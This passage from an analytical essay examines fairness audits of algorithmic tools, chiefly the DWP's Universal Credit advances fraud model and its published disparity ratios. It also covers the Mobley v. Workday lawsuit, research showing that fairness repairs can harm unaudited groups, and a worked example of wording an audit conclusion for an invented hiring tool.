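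The result for couples also meets DWP's standard, since both ratios are below 1, but calling it good seems wrong. The model refers couples nearly as often as single people, but its referrals of couples are correct about a quarter as often. If one in five referrals of single claimants is correct, fewer than one in 20 referrals of couples is, and couples get mistaken referrals about as often as single people do (0.99 times). If half of the referrals of single claimants are correct, couples get mistaken referrals 1.46 times as often. DWP published the ratios without the rates behind them, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

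Other DWP figures point towards the lower rate. The department estimates fraud and error on advances at no more than £60 million, or 7.5% of the total, and says that the model is about three times as good as random selection at finding fraud. If fraudulent requests are about as common as their share of the money, at most about 22% of the requests the model refers are fraudulent, so most of the people it refers have done nothing wrong.

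Some of the verdicts also depend on the comparison group. DWP chose people aged 35 to 44 because they made the most requests. If it had chosen people aged 25 to 34, the referral ratio for people aged 45 to 54 would have been 1.35 ÷ 1.13, or 1.19, and would no longer have been notable. Their ratio for correct referrals would have been 0.86 ÷ 1.22, or 0.70, and would have become notable. People aged 55 to 65 have notable disparities on both measures with either comparison group, so that finding is much more secure.

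Whether the model passes on nationality depends on the definition of fairness. Its referrals of non-UK nationals are correct about as often as its referrals of UK nationals, so it would satisfy an auditor who wants referrals to be equally accurate for both groups. But it refers non-UK nationals at more than twice the rate, so honest applicants among them are also more than twice as likely to face a check. DWP decided that this result, like the one for age, justified retraining the model.

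### The department's reasons and its critics

DWP's strongest argument is that a referral does little harm. An employee makes every decision without seeing the model's score or knowing that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in some low-risk cases. When the employee approves a referred request, the median delay is one day. According to the model's entry in the government's register of algorithms, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, every claimant previously had to attend a face-to-face appointment to get an advance.

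Some critics accept part of this. The legal campaign group Foxglove concluded in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that one of DWP's fraud algorithms did not appear to control investigations or the outcome of a claim, because caseworkers saw a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases without seeing the scores.

But a check burdens claimants even if they are then paid. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, noted in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* that older claimants and non-UK nationals were more likely to have to find and provide extra evidence. A median of one day also doesn't show how long the slowest payments took, and people ask for advances because they need money now.

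The safeguards also don't supply the missing evidence. Human decisions may correct the model's mistakes or add new ones. In the Dutch student grant case, the disparity grew considerably when staff chose whom to visit. DWP counts a referral as correct whenever the employee refuses the advance, so if employees were harsher on one group, referrals from that group would look more accurate.

According to *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Amnesty objected that DWP designed the data systems and then cited missing data as the reason it couldn't test for bias by race or sex. The charity Public Law Project had already complained, in *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, that publishing more analyses would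 not be enough while data on some protected characteristics were so limited.

The charity also doubts that the model's benefits justify the burden on claimants. DWP's most senior official, Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. He added that DWP's controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud indirectly. That is plausible, but those controls include many things besides the model.

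A reader can accept all of DWP's reasons and still have grounds to reject its wording. They support a claim that the typical referral causes little delay. But the assessment contains no results for sex, race, religion or five other protected characteristics, so it can't support a claim of minimal concerns about discrimination on those grounds. DWP could have written that the model refers claimants aged 45 and over too often, that it refers non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, and that nobody knows how it treats women, ethnic minorities or disabled people.

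### Before and after the July 2025 assessment

DWP had reached a similar conclusion from an analysis in February 2024. According to Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, the department said in its annual report that a fairness analysis of the advances model raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination", but left out the results. DWP argued that publishing them could help fraudsters.

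The charity later obtained an 11-page analysis under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* reports similar findings from internal documents about the model and several pilot tools.

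The 2025 assessment was a clear improvement because DWP published the ratios and committed to changing the model. DWP also described the features more cautiously, as "reported illness" and "couple contract" where the press had written about disability and marital status. Yet its conclusion hardly changed: it had no "immediate concerns" when it withheld the results, and "minimal concerns" when it published a ratio of 2.80 for people in their late fifties.

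DWP promised to retrain the model and then repeat the analysis to see whether the disparities by age and nationality had shrunk. Trendall reported in April 2026 that details of the retraining would appear in an "effectiveness assessment" later that year. DWP wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about this assessment in July, and the committee published the letter in September (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). Effectiveness is a separate question from fairness, because a retrained model could catch more fraud and still refer too many older people.

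The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model in August 2026. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA said that DWP had shown it classified information and that it was satisfied that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". It concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage.

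The first finding doesn't establish the second, because a model can treat nationalities differently without using nationality as an input. DWP's figures show that this model refers non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. That figure includes people from outside the EU, and DWP published no separate figure for EU citizens. The IMA may have seen better evidence in private.

In October 2026, an MP asked DWP how many claims its models had referred for investigation, and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. The advances model refers payment requests to staff for a decision, so the answer may be accurate, but the public still has only the 2025 ratios.

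The gaps in the data will matter more as DWP adds models. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports four more in development or testing. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), one model now on trial helps pick existing claims for review. If too few of the people it picks have answered the equality questions, DWP will again be unable to measure most legally protected characteristics.

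### Race on the list, age in court

An audit can also test every feature its rules require and still miss one that becomes the basis of a lawsuit. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in a federal court in California, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He said that he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and that none had hired him.

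In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in *Mobley v. Workday* but let the claims about unjustified disparities proceed on the theory that a software company can be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over whom the software had denied a recommendation since September 2020. Workday denies discriminating, and neither ruling decided whether the software disadvantages older people.

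New York's required audit compares applicants by sex, by race, and by the two combined. The ratios it produces for a hiring tool are therefore no evidence for or against a claim about age, and an employer that cited them in response to an age claim would not be addressing it. This is true of any hiring tool and implies nothing about how Workday's products would do in an audit.

The audit might bear on a claim about race, but that would depend on which applicants it covered. Workday argued that its customers use its software in different ways, so applicants to different employers had not been subject to one common practice. If that is right, a ratio pooled from many employers would be weak evidence about how any one of them treated Black applicants.

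### Repairing one feature can damage another

The consequences that worry Jacobs and Wallach include what people do after a fail. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 11 methods for making a model fairer. Developers usually apply such methods to one protected attribute at a time. Across a range of datasets, models and fairness metrics, this reduced fairness on the ignored attributes in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in 88.3% for the worst method.

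The average is less alarming if it includes very small changes, because almost any change to a model shifts its results for other groups a little, and about half of those shifts would make matters worse even if the repair had no systematic effect. Chance can't explain the 88.3% figure, however. The researchers also found that handling several attributes together reduced accuracy only slightly more than handling one, although the effect on the F1-score, another measure of performance, was about twice as large with two attributes as with one. A developer therefore can't excuse a narrow repair by saying that a wider one would ruin the model's accuracy.

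The invented tool shows how the damage can happen. Suppose the employer has room for 800 interviews and adjusts the tool so that it selects 40% of applicants with a career gap and 40% of everyone else. The 300 women and 100 men with a gap now get 160 interviews instead of 80. The other 80 have to come from people without a gap, and if the tool cuts women and men in proportion, the results change like this:

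| Group | Selected before | Selected after |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a career gap (300) | 60 | 120 |
| Men with a career gap (100) | 20 | 40 |
| Women without a gap (700) | 340 | 302 |
| Men without a gap (900) | 380 | 338 |
| All women (1,000) | 400 | 422 |
| All men (1,000) | 400 | 378 |

The repair worked, but the impact ratio by sex has fallen from 1.0 to 0.90, with men now worse off. The tool had always favoured women among people without a career gap, and the penalty for gaps had cancelled that out in the totals. A ratio of 0.90 still passes the four-fifths rule, and the employer may reasonably prefer the new results. But it can only make that choice if it measures the ratio by sex again after the repair.

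DWP can't do this for most characteristics. If it retrains the model to treat older people and non-UK nationals better, the model could treat women or an ethnic minority worse. DWP couldn't detect this, because age is the only protected characteristic it can measure.

### Interpreting a fail

When a tool fails the audit, someone needs to explain the difference the audit found, and the explanation may not involve unfairness. In the warehouse example, disabled applicants had a ratio of 0.47, and the demands of the job could explain nearly all of that gap or very little of it. No one can say whether the tool's results were unfair to them until the employer finds out how many of them could do the lifting.

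A model can also fail because it refers a group less often than other people. DWP's ratio for people who reported an illness is 0.37, well below its range of 0.80 to 1.25. A regulator who simply counted notable disparities would count this one against the model, although few people would want DWP to check more sick claimants just to equalize the referral rates.

A failing ratio also does not identify the cause. The penalty for career gaps might come from how the tool counts months of experience, from managers' ratings in the training data, or from a filter that the employer switched on. Each cause needs a different remedy. Adjusting the scores of people with a gap would raise the ratio in all three cases, but it would leave a faulty count of experience in place for everyone else.

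An employer that fails an audit should still have to produce evidence for any innocent explanation it offers, as American employers must when they defend a test that disadvantages a protected group. The employer has a strong incentive to find such an explanation, and it holds most of the records needed to test one. Until it produces that evidence, the fail should be described as an unexplained disparity.

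### Wording the conclusion

For the invented tool, the auditor could write:

> We compared the selection rates of 2,000 applicants, of whom the tool selected 800 for interview. We chose the features, the categories and ten comparisons before seeing any results. Women and men had the same selection rate (40%), and so did racial groups A and B, though the data are compatible with true differences of up to about four percentage points in either direction. The tool selected women in group B less often than all other applicants (30% against 43%), and the same was true of men in group A. It also selected fewer applicants aged 40 or over (37% against 45%), fewer who reported a disability (20% against 42%) and fewer with a career gap of more than six months (20% against 45%). Chance is an unlikely explanation for any of these differences, but we do not know what caused them or whether the job's requirements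 justify them. Applicants with an old browser also had a lower selection rate (30% against 41%), but they were too few for us to rule out chance. The employer has no records of applicants' first language, religion or sexual orientation, so we did not test these features. We also did not test whether the tool recognises capable applicants equally well in every group, or how managers chose among the people it selected.

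This text doesn't describe the tool as fair, unbiased or compliant, or the employer as discriminatory. A reader who cares only about race can see that the audit found no difference between groups A and B, and that this comparison leaves other questions about race open.

The employer will want something shorter for its careers page. It could accurately say, "An audit found equal selection rates for women and men, but lower rates for older applicants, disabled applicants, people with career gaps and some combinations of sex and race." "Our tool passed an independent bias audit" would be misleading, and it wouldn't mean much even in New York, where the law sets no ratio that a tool has to reach.

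The conclusion should also state the dates of the applications and the version of the tool. If the vendor retrains the model next month, the figures will describe a tool that the employer no longer uses. DWP's ratios have the same limit because they cover requests from April 2024 to March 2025, before the retraining that DWP promised.
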